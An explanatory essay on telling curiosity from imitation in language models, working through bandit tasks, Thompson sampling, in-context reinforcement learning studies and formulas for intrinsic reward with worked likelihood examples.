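# Telling curiosity from imitation in language models trained on human text

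## Curiosity, imitation and the record of human inquiry in text

A language model is a computer program that generates text one piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities learned from a very large body of human writing. Some of its behavior looks like curiosity. It generates questions for users and, when a task leaves the choice open, often selects options whose results it has not yet observed. Something inside the model may act as a reward for information, leading it to choose the options from which it can learn most. Or the model may continue the text as a human writer would, and human writers are curious. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing statistical models, which is hard because both explanations predict the same choices in a wide range of situations.

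In a simple hypothetical experiment, a researcher describes three slot machines to a language model. Machines A and B have each been pulled ten times and paid out about half the time, while machine C has been pulled only once. The researcher offers one more pull, which will pay nothing, and lets the model choose the machine. The model picks C and says that C has the least data.

A *curiosity model* explains this choice by an internal reward. It is a mathematical model of an agent whose choices depend partly on how much information each option offers, which the agent calculates from what it already knows. One more result would barely change its estimate for A or B but might greatly change its estimate for C, so C has the largest reward. *Boredom and curiosity* gives a similar psychological definition, in which human curiosity arises from specific gaps in a person's own knowledge.

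An *imitation predictor* does whatever a human writer would most probably have done in the same context, and it has no reward for information. Stories, bug reports and laboratory write-ups often describe people who tried two things thoroughly and then turned to the third, so "C" is the likely continuation of a transcript like this one, whether or not the predictor has anything to learn from C.

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, classified the questions that assistants asked users in four public collections of chats. Between 17% and 28% of the questions asked about explanations, assumptions, alternatives or missing knowledge; many of the others asked for task details or offered to continue. People wrote the assistant's replies in one collection, OASST1, and language models wrote them in the other three. The rate in OASST1 is in the same range as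 the rates in the others, as we would roughly expect if the models were imitating people. But the collections differ in users and topics, and similar rates can have different causes.

### Next-word training and what follows it

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a corpus of unstructured text (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the human author wrote slightly more probable. Kandpal and colleagues trained one model on one trillion tokens and another on two trillion.

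A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. Given the slot-machine transcript, it assigns probabilities to "A", "B" and "C" that amount to a forecast of what the writer of such a document would have written next. Training rewarded accurate forecasts, with no reward for gaining information about slot machines. This makes a base model the nearest real thing to an imitation predictor, though the match isn't guaranteed, because the training objective doesn't determine how the network makes its forecasts. A network might forecast curious writers by working out what each writer doesn't yet know, and that kind of machinery could in principle come to guide the network's own choices too.

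Nearly all models that the public uses have also gone through *post-training*, in which developers train the model further on human ratings of its answers or on rewards for completed tasks. This matters for the comparison because post-training scores the model's own behavior. If looking something up before acting tends to earn the reward, training can strengthen that habit whether or not human writers had it. Ratings can instead steer the model toward questions that raters find polite and safe.

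Some evidence suggests that post-trained models are curious about different things than people are. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) used the number of questions per topic on Yahoo! Answers as a measure of what people want to know, and asked six language models to rank the same 16 topics by how curious people would be about them. They found poor agreement between the two. The highest rank correlation was 0.17, for the smallest model, and the other five were negative, down to −0.29 for GPT-4o. They suggest heavier post-training as one possible reason. A simpler possibility is that the users of one question site are not representative of the many writers whose text the models learned from.

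### Scoring an explanation by the choices it predicts

To compare the two explanations, a researcher writes each as a model that assigns a probability to every option before each choice is made. Most such models have a few adjustable numbers, such as the weight a curiosity model gives to information relative to payoff. *Fitting* the model means finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. That probability, called the *likelihood*, is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each recorded choice, and it serves as the model's score.

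Multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives an extremely small number, so analysts add their logarithms instead. The unit for natural logarithms is the *nat*. A lead of 1 nat means the data were about 2.7 times as probable under one model as under the other. A lead of 3 nats means they were about 20 times as probable, which gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the leading model if the two seemed equally plausible beforehand.

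Suppose the experimenter repeats the slot-machine question many times with fresh machines. The curiosity model gives the neglected machine a probability of 0.7 each time, and the imitation predictor gives it 0.6. The curiosity model gains 0.15 nats whenever the language model picks the neglected machine and loses 0.29 whenever it picks one of the others. If the language model picks the neglected machine seven times in ten, the average gain is about 0.02 nats per choice, and it takes roughly 140 choices to build up a lead of 3 nats. But if the imitation predictor has an adjustable number of its own that sharpens or flattens its probabilities, fitting can raise its 0.6 to 0.7 and remove the lead. More repetitions of this task won't restore it.

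A likelihood also means little unless it is compared with that of a serious alternative. In *Intrinsically Motivated Graph Exploration Using Network Theories of Human Curiosity*, Patankar, Ouellet and colleagues (2023) trained simulated explorers on rewards taken from two theories of human curiosity, then used them to predict which films, books and Wikipedia pages people would go to. The predictions were better than those of PageRank, which ranks a page by the links leading to it. Standard PageRank ignores what the visitor has already seen, so the result mainly shows that a person's path so far helps to predict the next step. A program trained on other visitors' paths would have been a much stronger comparison, and is the one needed to test the imitation explanation.

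### Traces of inquiry in the training text

The imitation explanation works only if the training text contains plenty of human inquiry in a form that a next-word predictor can learn. The Common Pile, an openly licensed corpus that Kandpal and colleagues assembled from 30 sources, contains several kinds of text like this. It includes question-and-answer pages from StackExchange, with each question, its answers and all the comments in a single document. It also includes discussion threads from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in it; the team collected about 177 million threads before filtering them by license. Another source is the Ubuntu software project's public chat logs since 2004, divided into one document per channel per day. Documents like these can show a predictor the successive steps of an inquiry, in which somebody lists what they have tried, admits what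 they still don't understand, and then asks a question or tries something new.

Research papers record inquiry, though they tend to leave out the attempts that led nowhere. Novels and travel books describe searches. The choice of topics also records inquiry. An encyclopedia article exists because somebody thought its subject worth looking into, so even text that contains no questions carries information about what people wanted to know.

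*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) classified the pages of a 200-billion-token web corpus by format. Personal blogs made up 22.9%, comment sections and discussion forums 8.3%, and encyclopedia-style articles 3.6%. Inquiry might occur in these formats, but the shares don't measure how much of a given blog is inquiry. The paper also searched for the mixture of formats that would best prepare a model for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and the search favored academic writing and question-and-answer forums. A developer who tunes training text for exam scores may therefore be adding human questions without intending to.

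In *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted "why" questions in 17.2 million posts made in 2023 in 200 large Reddit communities. The word "why" appeared in 732,752 post titles. A language model classified about 669,000 of these, nearly 4% of all the posts, as genuine requests for an explanation, and human raters confirmed about nine in ten of its judgments in a sample of 200. The count leaves out questions without the word "why", so the total number of questions must be much higher.

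Shi and colleagues then took 15 of the communities and compared the nouns in the "why" questions with the nouns each community had used in statements of cause and effect over the previous three years. On average, 91.7% of the nouns in the questions had already appeared in those statements. They conclude that curiosity grows out of existing beliefs. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any title would share most of its vocabulary with three years of discussion in the same community. But the overlap matters for the imitation explanation whatever its cause, because questions that reuse a community's words are easier to predict from earlier text.

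A longer record of one person's inquiry comes from Charles Darwin, who listed the books he read between 1837 and 1860. Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2015), in *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks*, found the full text of nearly all the English non-fiction on the list and described each book as a mixture of 80 topics. They then measured how surprising each book's mixture would be to a reader who expected more of the previous one. The average over 647 records was 10.78 bits per step. Shuffled versions of the list, in which no book appeared before it was published, averaged 11.41. A reader who always chose the most similar unread book would have averaged about 2.11. Darwin stayed closer to the topics of the previous book than chance would predict, but still ranged very widely.

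Darwin's reading habits also changed. A statistical search that used no biographical information found a break on 16 September 1854, one week after his journal records that he began sorting his notes on species. From then on, successive books differed more from each other than in the shuffled lists. The model with this break made the data 14 times as probable as a model without it, a difference of 2.61 nats. When Murdock and colleagues compared each book with everything Darwin had read before it, they found a break in May 1846 that made the data 479 times as probable, a difference of 6.17 nats. By the standard of 3 nats, the evidence is suggestive for the 1854 break and strong for the 1846 one.

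Darwin's reading list is text, so a model trained to predict many lists like it could learn to stay near one subject for some years and then roam. The reading lists it generated would then show much the same pattern of surprise, even if the model computed no surprise of its own.

People usually leave no text behind when they look something up, so researchers need logs of what they opened to study this behavior. Ordinary training text does not include these logs. In *Architectural styles of curiosity in global Wikipedia mobile app readership*, Zhou, Patankar and colleagues (2024) studied such logs for 482,760 readers in 14 languages. They treated the articles each reader opened as a network, joined by the links between them. Some readers built tight networks around a subject and others built loose, scattered ones, as volunteers had in an earlier laboratory study.

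The team also simulated several processes that might produce these networks. One simulated reader drifted toward popular pages, sometimes by links and sometimes from outside. Another foraged in a Lévy flight, a pattern of many short steps and an occasional long leap that theorists regard as an efficient way to search. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different), the popularity-driven reader's networks differed from the real ones by about 0.3, the forager's by about 0.4, and those of two cruder simulations by about 0.7. The comparison can therefore rule out some processes, but it can hardly show whether following popularity or foraging for information is the better match. The forager was also at a disadvantage, because its settings came from the laboratory volunteers and the team did not refit them to the app's readers.

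### When data cannot decide between two models

Statisticians call the underlying issue *identifiability*, which is whether someone could, even in principle, use the available data to tell two models apart. A researcher can run into this problem in two different ways.

Data on choices cannot distinguish two models that give the same probability to every choice in every possible situation. For example, suppose an imitation predictor learned perfectly from writers who all followed one curiosity formula, and always had exactly the same information as the writer it was imitating. Its choices would match those of the curiosity model. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to look inside the network or change its training.

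Far more often, the models agree only in the situations that somebody happened to test. Dubey and Griffiths (2017) give an example with human subjects in *A rational analysis of curiosity*. They propose that people are most curious about whatever would most improve their chances of responding well in the future. If every item is equally likely to come up again, this proposal predicts the most curiosity about the item a person knows least about, and so does an older theory that equates curiosity with novelty. If familiar items are more likely to come up again, the proposal predicts the most curiosity about items the person knows moderately well, while the novelty theory still predicts the most curiosity about the least known.

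Dubey and Griffiths tested this on 298 people with 40 trivia questions. Participants rated how confident they were about each answer, and could later reveal answers by waiting ten seconds for each, before taking a quiz that paid for correct responses. One group knew that the quiz questions would be drawn at random, while the other knew that the quiz would favor questions on which they had rated themselves confident. The relation between confidence and curiosity changed with the kind of quiz, as the usefulness proposal predicts. The random quiz alone could not have distinguished the two theories, however many people took part, because their formulas are the same in that setting.

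The slot-machine task has the same weakness as the random quiz. Both explanations predict that the language model will favor machine C, and with one or two adjustable parameters each, both can match how strongly it does. Another task might still distinguish them. The most promising are those in which a human writer in the language model's position would already know what the model does not.

Even a clear answer would explain only what drives the model's choices. An internal reward for information can be as simple as a line of code that gives an agent a bonus for going to places it has seldom visited, and engineers have put such bonuses into programs that nobody thinks have feelings. Finding either such a reward or pure imitation in a language model would therefore not settle whether the model experiences curiosity, or anything at all. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues likewise use "model curiosity"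 in their study of chat questions to refer to observable behavior, without attributing an inner psychological state to the model.

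## Why a predictor of curious writers explores too

A person has tried option A four times, and it has paid out three times. They have never tried option B and have many rounds left. B could be better than A, but they can only find out by giving up a turn on A.

One well-known rule for this situation is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The person begins by treating every payoff rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each option (a uniform prior). After each result, the person updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives the *posterior*. Before every choice, the person draws one payoff rate at random from A's posterior and one from B's, and takes the option with the higher draw.

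After three payoffs in four tries, the posterior for A is Beta(4, 2), which has a mean of 2/3. The posterior for B is still flat. If the draw for A is *x*, the draw for B beats it with probability 1 − *x*. Averaging this over the draws for A gives 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so the person tries B one time in three. Someone who took the option with the higher expected payoff would choose A every time, because A's is 2/3 and B's is 1/2.

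Suppose a language model trains on a huge number of records written by people like this. After three payoffs in four tries of A and no tries of B, these people choose B next a third of the time, so the most accurate forecast gives B a probability of 1/3. If an experimenter then lets the model choose by sampling from its own forecast, it also tries B a third of the time, even though its training included no reward for information or payoffs.

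### The best forecast of an explorer

The same argument works with other numbers. Let *h* be the history on the page, which includes every choice and result so far. The writers choose option *a* with probability π(*a* | *h*), and the predictor forecasts it with probability *q*(*a* | *h*). Next-word training penalizes the predictor by −ln *q* for whichever option the writer chose. Averaged over many writers with the same history, this penalty is lowest when *q* equals π. In the example, the average penalty is 0.637 nats per choice if the predictor gives B a probability of 1/3, 0.693 if it gives 1/2, and 0.838 if it gives 1/10.

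The predictor also matches the Thompson sampler on later choices. If B succeeds on its first try, the sampler's probability of choosing it again rises to 11/21 (about 0.52). If B fails, the probability falls to 1/7. The records include both outcomes, so a good predictor learns these probabilities too. When it plays by itself, it will try the unknown option now and then, usually drop it after a failure, and often return to it after a success.

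Thompson sampling has no explicit reward for information. It sometimes chooses B because a wide posterior sometimes produces a high draw. If the writers instead followed a curiosity model that adds a bonus for the information each option offers, the best predictor would reproduce that model's probabilities. The argument holds for either model, but only if the writers act on the visible history alone, since a writer with private knowledge of B would choose differently from one who saw only that history.

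Real text mixes many kinds of writer, so the best forecast is an average of their rules, weighted by how likely each kind of writer is given the history. Suppose half the writers use Thompson sampling and half always take the higher expected payoff. If an experimenter dictated everybody's first four choices, the history gives no clue to which kind of writer produced it, and the forecast for B is 1/6. A researcher who fitted a curiosity model to the predictor's choices could easily mistake this average over two kinds of writer for a weak preference for information.

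When both explanations give B a probability of 1/3, no number of choices can distinguish them. If the imitation predictor has learned imperfectly and gives B a probability of 0.30, it falls behind by about 0.0026 nats per choice, so the other explanation needs about 1,160 choices to build a lead of 3 nats. Even then, the lead would mostly be evidence that the imitation predictor is slightly inaccurate.

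### Exploration learned from the right answers

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested a purer version of this argument in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, using training data that contain no explorers to copy. The team simulated *bandits*, which are choices among options with unknown payoffs. Each bandit had five options, with average payoffs between 0 and 1. For each bandit, they generated a log of up to 500 more or less random choices and their payoffs. They then trained a network called the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, to name the best option from the log alone (a transformer is the kind of network behind most language models). The team knew the true averages from the simulation, so the answers used in training were always right.

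They then let the network play new bandits, starting from an empty log and drawing each choice from its own forecast. They measured its *regret*, the payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option. Over 500 rounds, its regret matched that of Thompson sampling and *UCB* (upper confidence bound), a rule that adds to each option's average payoff a bonus that shrinks as the option gets more tries. Both rules explore by design, but DPT's training included no examples of an agent choosing in order to learn.

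DPT explores because sampling an action from its prediction is, by definition, Thompson sampling. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) describes Thompson sampling as drawing actions from the predictive distribution over the optimal action, which is the distribution DPT learns to output. If option A has succeeded in three of four tries and option B is untried, B has a 1/3 probability of being the better option under a uniform prior, so a network that samples from its prediction will choose B a third of the time. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) had already described training a Thompson sampler as much the same as training a sequence predictor, except that the target is an expert's action.

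The confound extends beyond curious writers. A predictor of people who already know the answer will also explore if it can't tell from the page what they know. But this exploration depends on drawing its answers at random. An experimenter who always takes the most probable answer would get A every time in this example, and could conclude that the same network has no interest in B.

Lee and colleagues proved that DPT's choices follow the same distribution as those of posterior sampling, which generalizes Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps. The proof assumes that the network fits its training distribution perfectly, that this distribution covers every situation the network will meet, and that the logs are *compliant*, meaning that each logged action depends only on what the log already shows. Under these conditions, any two sources of logs that cover the same histories, such as random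 choices and Thompson sampling, lead to the same trained network.

Compliance makes a difference in practice. Lee and colleagues trained a second network on logs that favored the best option, as an informed expert's would. Its choices from fixed logs resembled those of a cautious rule that penalizes uncertain options, which is close to the opposite of curiosity, even though the training objective was the same.

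The argument may still apply to human text, even though such text rarely gives payoffs as numbers. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) replaced the payoffs in the logs with comparisons showing only which of two actions or courses of action was preferable, and the trained networks still adapted to new tasks. A travel forum where people say which of two hotels they liked better could therefore provide enough information, at least in principle.

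### How far the imitation can stray

Perfect fit is a strong assumption. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) analyze what happens without it in *Transformers as Decision Makers*. They separate the program that produces the training histories from the expert whose actions the network learns to predict. They prove that the network learns to imitate the expert's average behavior given the visible history, averaging over anything else the expert knew. If the expert always names the best option, this average is Thompson sampling.

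Their upper limit on the imitation error grows with the square root of a number *R*, which measures how far the training histories differ from those the imitated rule would produce. Each choice in a history has a ratio, the rule's probability of making that choice divided by the history-maker's. *R* is the product of these ratios over all rounds, averaged over the histories the rule would produce. If the training histories come from the same source as the actions to be predicted, *R* is 1. If they come from coin flips between two options and the rule always makes one definite choice, *R* doubles each round. After ten rounds it is 1,024, so the limit is 32 times higher, and bringing it back down takes roughly a thousand times as many training histories. The true error may be much smaller than the limit.

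Ordinary text is at the favorable end of this scale. The person who wrote the earlier steps of a bug report usually wrote the next one too, so *R* is about 1 when the model predicts more text of the same sort. The guarantee holds only in that case. Lin and colleagues note that in early experiments their networks performed poorly with shifted payoffs or with more rounds than in training.

Their main experiments show how faithfully a network can reproduce a rule, including its weaknesses. On bandits with five options that each gave a reward or nothing, Thompson sampling had higher regret than UCB, and the network trained on best-option answers tracked Thompson sampling. Half of its training histories came from Thompson sampling and half from random choice, but the network always learned to predict the best option, whatever choice came next in the history.

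### Copying the whole course of learning

Forecasting human text more closely resembles *algorithm distillation*, which trains a predictor on complete learning histories, from a program's first clumsy attempts to its competent play. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. In one experiment, the histories came from UCB playing bandits with ten options for 100 rounds. During training, payoffs fell mostly on the odd-numbered options. In the test they fell mostly on the even-numbered ones, and the predictor still did nearly as well as UCB, so it can't simply have memorized which options tended to pay.

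The same kind of network, trained only on expert records with the learning left out, did poorly on the bandits and failed to explore at all in most of the harder tasks. When both networks started with a record from partway through learning, the expert-only network stayed at about the level of that record, while the network trained on learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal. However, the network trained on learning histories needed a long memory. In tasks where an agent searches a simulated room for something invisible, the network had to see two to four earlier attempts before it learned well.

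If imitation is the explanation, these results imply that a language model would have to learn exploration from documents that preserve the failed attempts, and see enough of each document at once to follow the inquiry. Forum threads and chat logs often qualify. Polished accounts that report only the successful method are more like the expert records. A later survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) attributes the early exploration and later exploitation of models trained on these histories to imitation of the source program.

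Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), is one example. It is the language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. This further training scored only the tokens that recorded participants' responses, so its only goal was to predict what people did.

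The team then had Centaur play the *horizon task* by itself. In this task, as *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes it, a player chooses between two slot machines whose average payoffs can change from game to game. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, sometimes three on one machine and one on the other, and the player then makes either one or six free choices. Information is useful only if the player has choices left, so exploring more in the longer games is a sign of deliberate information-seeking, which psychologists call directed exploration.

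Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78. Binz and colleagues also estimated an information bonus for each, the weight a player seems to put on learning about the less-tried machine, and found similar levels in both. So a standard curiosity analysis would find a humanlike preference for information in a model that was only trained to copy humans. The original Llama may have contributed to this, but Binz and colleagues say that many language models show no directed exploration on this task, which suggests that Centaur's exploration came mostly from training on human choices.

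That last observation also limits the equivalence argument, which shows that a sufficiently good imitator of explorers would explore, but not how good any given language model is at imitating them. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the language model Qwen 2.5 on UCB's choices. Some models learned from written-out UCB calculations, and others earned a reward whenever they made the choice UCB would have made. Their regret was comparable to UCB's, but they were greedier, and they were more likely than the untrained versions to give up on a good option after a few bad results. Some models trained to match UCB outperformed it on average by exploring less. Total scores would have hidden this difference, so a comparison has to use the individual choices. A language model that explores less than people do may still be imitating them, but inexactly.

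### Computation, uncertainty and origin

Arguments about whether a model is "really" curious or "only" imitating tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One question is how the network computes the choice. It could arrive at 1/3 by tracking how likely each payoff rate is for each option, or it could have stored the fact that people with a record like this one switch about a third of the time. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) studied networks with memory that had trained on many related prediction and bandit tasks. It found that these networks behaved like ideal Bayesian agents and had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other. This suggests that the networks do track uncertainty, at least in small networks on simple tasks.

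More recent tests of DPT suggest the opposite. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) checked two properties that any exact posterior sampler must have in these tasks. The first is that the order of the results must not matter. For example, three wins and then a loss on A should give the same probabilities as the loss followed by the three wins. The second is that the current probability of choosing an option must equal its average after one more imagined step. In the two-option example, trying B leads to 11/21 or 1/7 with equal chance, which average to the current 1/3.

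DPT and two variants of it failed. The most relevant variant learned to predict the next choice and payoff in records of Thompson sampling, much as a language model learns to continue text. On one type of bandit its regret closely followed Thompson sampling's, but it failed the order test everywhere and the averaging test in nearly every setting. A rebuilt version of DPT that could not register order still failed when the team replaced the individual payoffs with others that had the same average. With 5,000 samples per test, even small departures are detectable, so the networks may still be close to Thompson sampling. But the failures show that matching its performance is poor evidence of matching its computation. Human writers would probably fail the order test too, since recent losses tend to be easier to remember, so order effects in a language model are no evidence against imitation.

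A language model may choose B because it represents a writer who hasn't tried B, whatever the model itself could predict about B. Similarly, a novelist who knows what is behind a door can write a convincing scene in which a character opens it to find out. A curiosity model, by contrast, is defined as calculating its reward from the agent's own state of knowledge. In the two-option example, the model and the writer have only the same four results, so the example can't show whose uncertainty led to the choice.

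The origin of the computation is a separate question. It may have come from forecasting human text, from rewards for success in post-training, or from a curiosity bonus that an engineer wrote into the training program. Examining the finished network doesn't always show which. Knowing the type of training doesn't settle the question either, because some of the Qwen models learned from rewards for imitating UCB.

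Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, added a bonus of this kind to DPT. During training, a second network estimated the average payoff of each option, and the main network received extra reward for favoring options whose estimates were badly wrong. After training, the pair of networks turned a history into a choice without the bonus, just as DPT does. Their exploration came partly from curiosity during training, even though they received no reward for information while they played.

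### Is an imitator that explores simply curious?

To predict curious writers well, a network may estimate how uncertain each option is, favor the uncertain ones, and use what it learns in the next choice. It would then be doing everything a curiosity model does, which is a serious objection to contrasting curiosity with imitation. Calling its behavior imitation would only describe how the network acquired it. People also pick up habits of inquiry from parents and teachers, and we don't usually think this makes their curiosity fake.

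The objection is right that a curiosity model correctly describes a network that computes a reward for information from its own state of knowledge and chooses accordingly, however it came to do so. But the objection depends on the network doing this, which is the point in dispute. The network's choices on histories like those in the training text can't show that it does, because they would look the same if it instead represented the writer's ignorance or had stored how often people switch.

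Training determines a model's forecasts only for histories that resemble the training text, so computations that give the same forecasts there can give different ones elsewhere. Yang and Chen saw this in their bandit experiments. As payoffs became noisier than in training, DPT's regret rose steeply. The version trained with the curiosity bonus had lower regret, especially when its training records were biased toward expert choices, although its advantage faded at the highest noise levels. When the bonus's weight was set to zero, it behaved much like DPT.

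DPT's decline in the new setting could come from imitation or from curiosity with a mistaken assumption. A genuine Thompson sampler that assumed the old noise level would also trust its first few results too much and settle on an option too early. To use such a setting as a test, a researcher has to work out beforehand what each explanation predicts for each choice.

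## Writing the two explanations as models that can be fitted

To forecast choices, a curiosity model needs a formula for the *intrinsic reward* (the reward an agent generates internally, apart from any payoff in the task) and a rule for turning rewards into choice probabilities. The imitation predictor needs a source of forecasts about what people would do. The outcome of a comparison can depend heavily on which of several sources the researcher picks.

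### Formulas for curiosity

Theorists disagree about what a curious agent seeks, so they have proposed several formulas for curiosity. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents that each sought a different intrinsic reward while moving between the states of an artificial environment.

*Novelty* is how rarely the agent has visited a state so far. The reward for visiting state *s* is −ln *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) = [*C*(*s*) + 1/*N*] / (*T* + 1). Here *C*(*s*) is the number of visits to *s*, *T* is the total number of visits to all states, and *N* is the number of states. The 1/*N* keeps the reward finite for a state the agent has never visited.

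*Surprise* is how improbable an observation was under the agent's expectations. If action *a* leads to result *y*, the reward is −ln *p*(*y* | *a*), where *p* is the agent's own probability estimate. Surprise doesn't always fade with experience. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still gets 0.693 nats from every toss, so an agent that seeks surprise ends up choosing the actions with the most random results.

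*Information gain* is how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about an unknown quantity θ, such as a payoff rate. If *p* is the agent's belief about θ and uncertainty is measured by entropy, *H*, the gain from seeing result *y* after action *a* is *H*[*p*(θ)] − *H*[*p*(θ | *y*, *a*)]. The agent has to choose *a* before it sees *y*, so a curiosity model uses the *expected information gain*, the average gain over the results the agent considers possible. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits this measure to Lindley in 1956. Expected information gain shrinks toward zero as the agent learns about θ, even if the results stay random.

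*Learning progress* is the rate at which the agent's predictions or performance are improving. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes robots whose reward is proportional to the recent fall in their prediction errors. A simple way to calculate this fall is to subtract the average error over later attempts from the average over earlier ones. A robot with this reward gets little from activities it has mastered or can't learn, so it spends most of its time on those where it is improving fastest.

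*Empowerment* is how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. It equals max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), the most information that the choice of action *A* in state *s* can carry about the next state *S*′. In a room with two doors that reliably lead to different places, empowerment is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If both doors lead to the same place, or each leads somewhere at random, it is 0. The agents in Gruaz and colleagues' study estimated empowerment from what they had learned so far. They therefore gave unexplored states an empowerment of 0, and they explored poorly.

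With few exceptions, the agents that sought information gain were best at discovering new states and learning how the environment worked, while those that sought novelty spread their visits most evenly. But the ranking changed considerably with the environment, so no single formula can represent curiosity everywhere. Researchers therefore have to choose a formula, and they can easily abuse that freedom, since fitting five formulas and reporting the best one gives the curiosity explanation five chances to fit the data well.

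### From rewards to choice probabilities

The usual choice rule, known as *softmax*, adds the intrinsic reward to the expected payoff and favors options with a higher total:

*P*(*a*) = exp[β*V*(*a*) + *wI*(*a*)] / Σ exp[β*V*(*b*) + *wI*(*b*)]

The sum runs over all the options *b*. *V* is an option's expected payoff and *I* its intrinsic reward. The two adjustable numbers are the value weight β and the information weight *w*. When both weights are small, the choices are close to random. In tasks where one choice leads to others, *V* and *I* can also include discounted future rewards, as they did for Gruaz and colleagues' agents.

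In the earlier example, option A has paid out three times in four tries, B is untried, and every payoff rate was equally likely beforehand. The uncertainty about B's next result is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. On average, 0.5 nats of this would remain even if B's payoff rate were known, because the result is partly chance. One trial of B is therefore expected to give 0.193 nats of information about its payoff rate. For A, the same calculation gives 0.6365 − 0.5611, or about 0.075 nats.

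Suppose the value weight is 10 and the information weight is about 8.3. B's expected payoff is 1/6 lower than A's, which subtracts 1.67 from B's score relative to A's. B's information is 0.118 nats higher, which adds 0.97. The total is −0.69, or −ln 2, so B is half as likely as A and has probability 1/3. Thompson sampling and its imitators give the same probability, so this history can't distinguish the two explanations.

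It can't even show that information matters. A value weight of 4.16 with an information weight of 0 also gives B a probability of 1/3, because a chooser who cares only about payoff but chooses noisily will sometimes take the worse option. Other intrinsic rewards fit equally well once their weights are adjusted:

| Intrinsic reward | One trial of A | One trial of B | Weight that gives B a probability of 1/3 (value weight 10) |
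|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.44 |
| Expected surprise | 0.637 | 0.693 | 17 |
| Expected information gain about the payoff rate | 0.075 | 0.193 | 8.3 |
| Expected change in the forecast of the next result | 0.010 | 0.059 | 20 |

The last row uses Gruaz and colleagues' version of information gain, which measures how much the forecast of the next result changes and ignores changes in the beliefs behind it. Two studies can therefore use "information weight" for quantities on quite different scales.

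Learning progress has no row because B has no record of errors to improve on, so the researcher would have to invent a starting value. A's learning progress depends on the order of its results. If the one failure came first, the average error fell by 0.29 nats between the first two tries and the last two; if it came last, the error rose by 0.40 nats. Empowerment has no effect in this task because either choice leads back to the same two options.

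Longer histories may not separate the two models, because a prediction that looks distinctive under one set of weights may vanish when the researcher fits the weights to all the data. With weights of 10 and 8.3, which came from the first history alone, the curiosity model gives B a probability of 0.62 after one success on B and 0.06 after one failure, while Thompson sampling gives 0.52 and 0.14. With a value weight of about 5.7 and an information weight of about 1.6, the curiosity model gives 0.32, 0.52 and 0.14 for the three histories, almost the same as Thompson sampling. The remaining difference on the first history provides about 0.0005 nats of evidence per choice, so a lead of 3 nats would take about 6,000 choices.

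### Whose knowledge goes into the bonus

These information values assume a reader who starts with no idea how often either machine pays. A language model might, for example, start with an estimate that slot machines pay about half the time, as firm as if it had already seen nine wins and nine losses on each. One trial of B would then be worth 0.024 nats and one of A 0.020. The difference would fall from 0.118 to 0.004 nats, so a weight of 8.3 would add almost nothing to B's appeal.

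A researcher who calculates the bonus from an ideal reader's beliefs is therefore testing whether the language model's choices resemble those of a curious ideal reader. To test the language model's own curiosity, the researcher has to measure its predictions separately from its choices.

If the researcher can read the model's probabilities, they can take the measurement from its forecasts. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives a suitable formula: the entropy of the model's answer to a question, minus the average entropy of the answer after some context is added. To apply this to option B, the researcher copies the conversation as it stood just before the choice and has the model forecast B's results in the copy. The researcher then makes two more copies, tells the model in one that B paid out and in the other that it did not,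 and asks for the forecast again in each. The researcher averages the two new entropies, weighted by the probability the model first gave each outcome, and subtracts that average from the entropy of the first forecast. Using copies keeps these questions from affecting the choice itself.

The size of the bonus depends on how many future results the model has to forecast. For the reader with no prior idea of the payoff rates, one trial of B gives only 0.057 nats of information about the next result from B. It gives more about the next ten results, and the amount approaches 0.193 nats as the number of results grows, because a long run nearly reveals the payoff rate. A researcher who calculates the bonus from the next result alone will underestimate it.

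Expected information gain can't be negative for an agent that updates its beliefs consistently, but a language model's forecasts may not be consistent. The networks in the previous section that failed the averaging test show how this can happen. If the estimated gains are often negative, or change when the researcher rewords the question, they don't yet measure anything that could serve as a state of knowledge.

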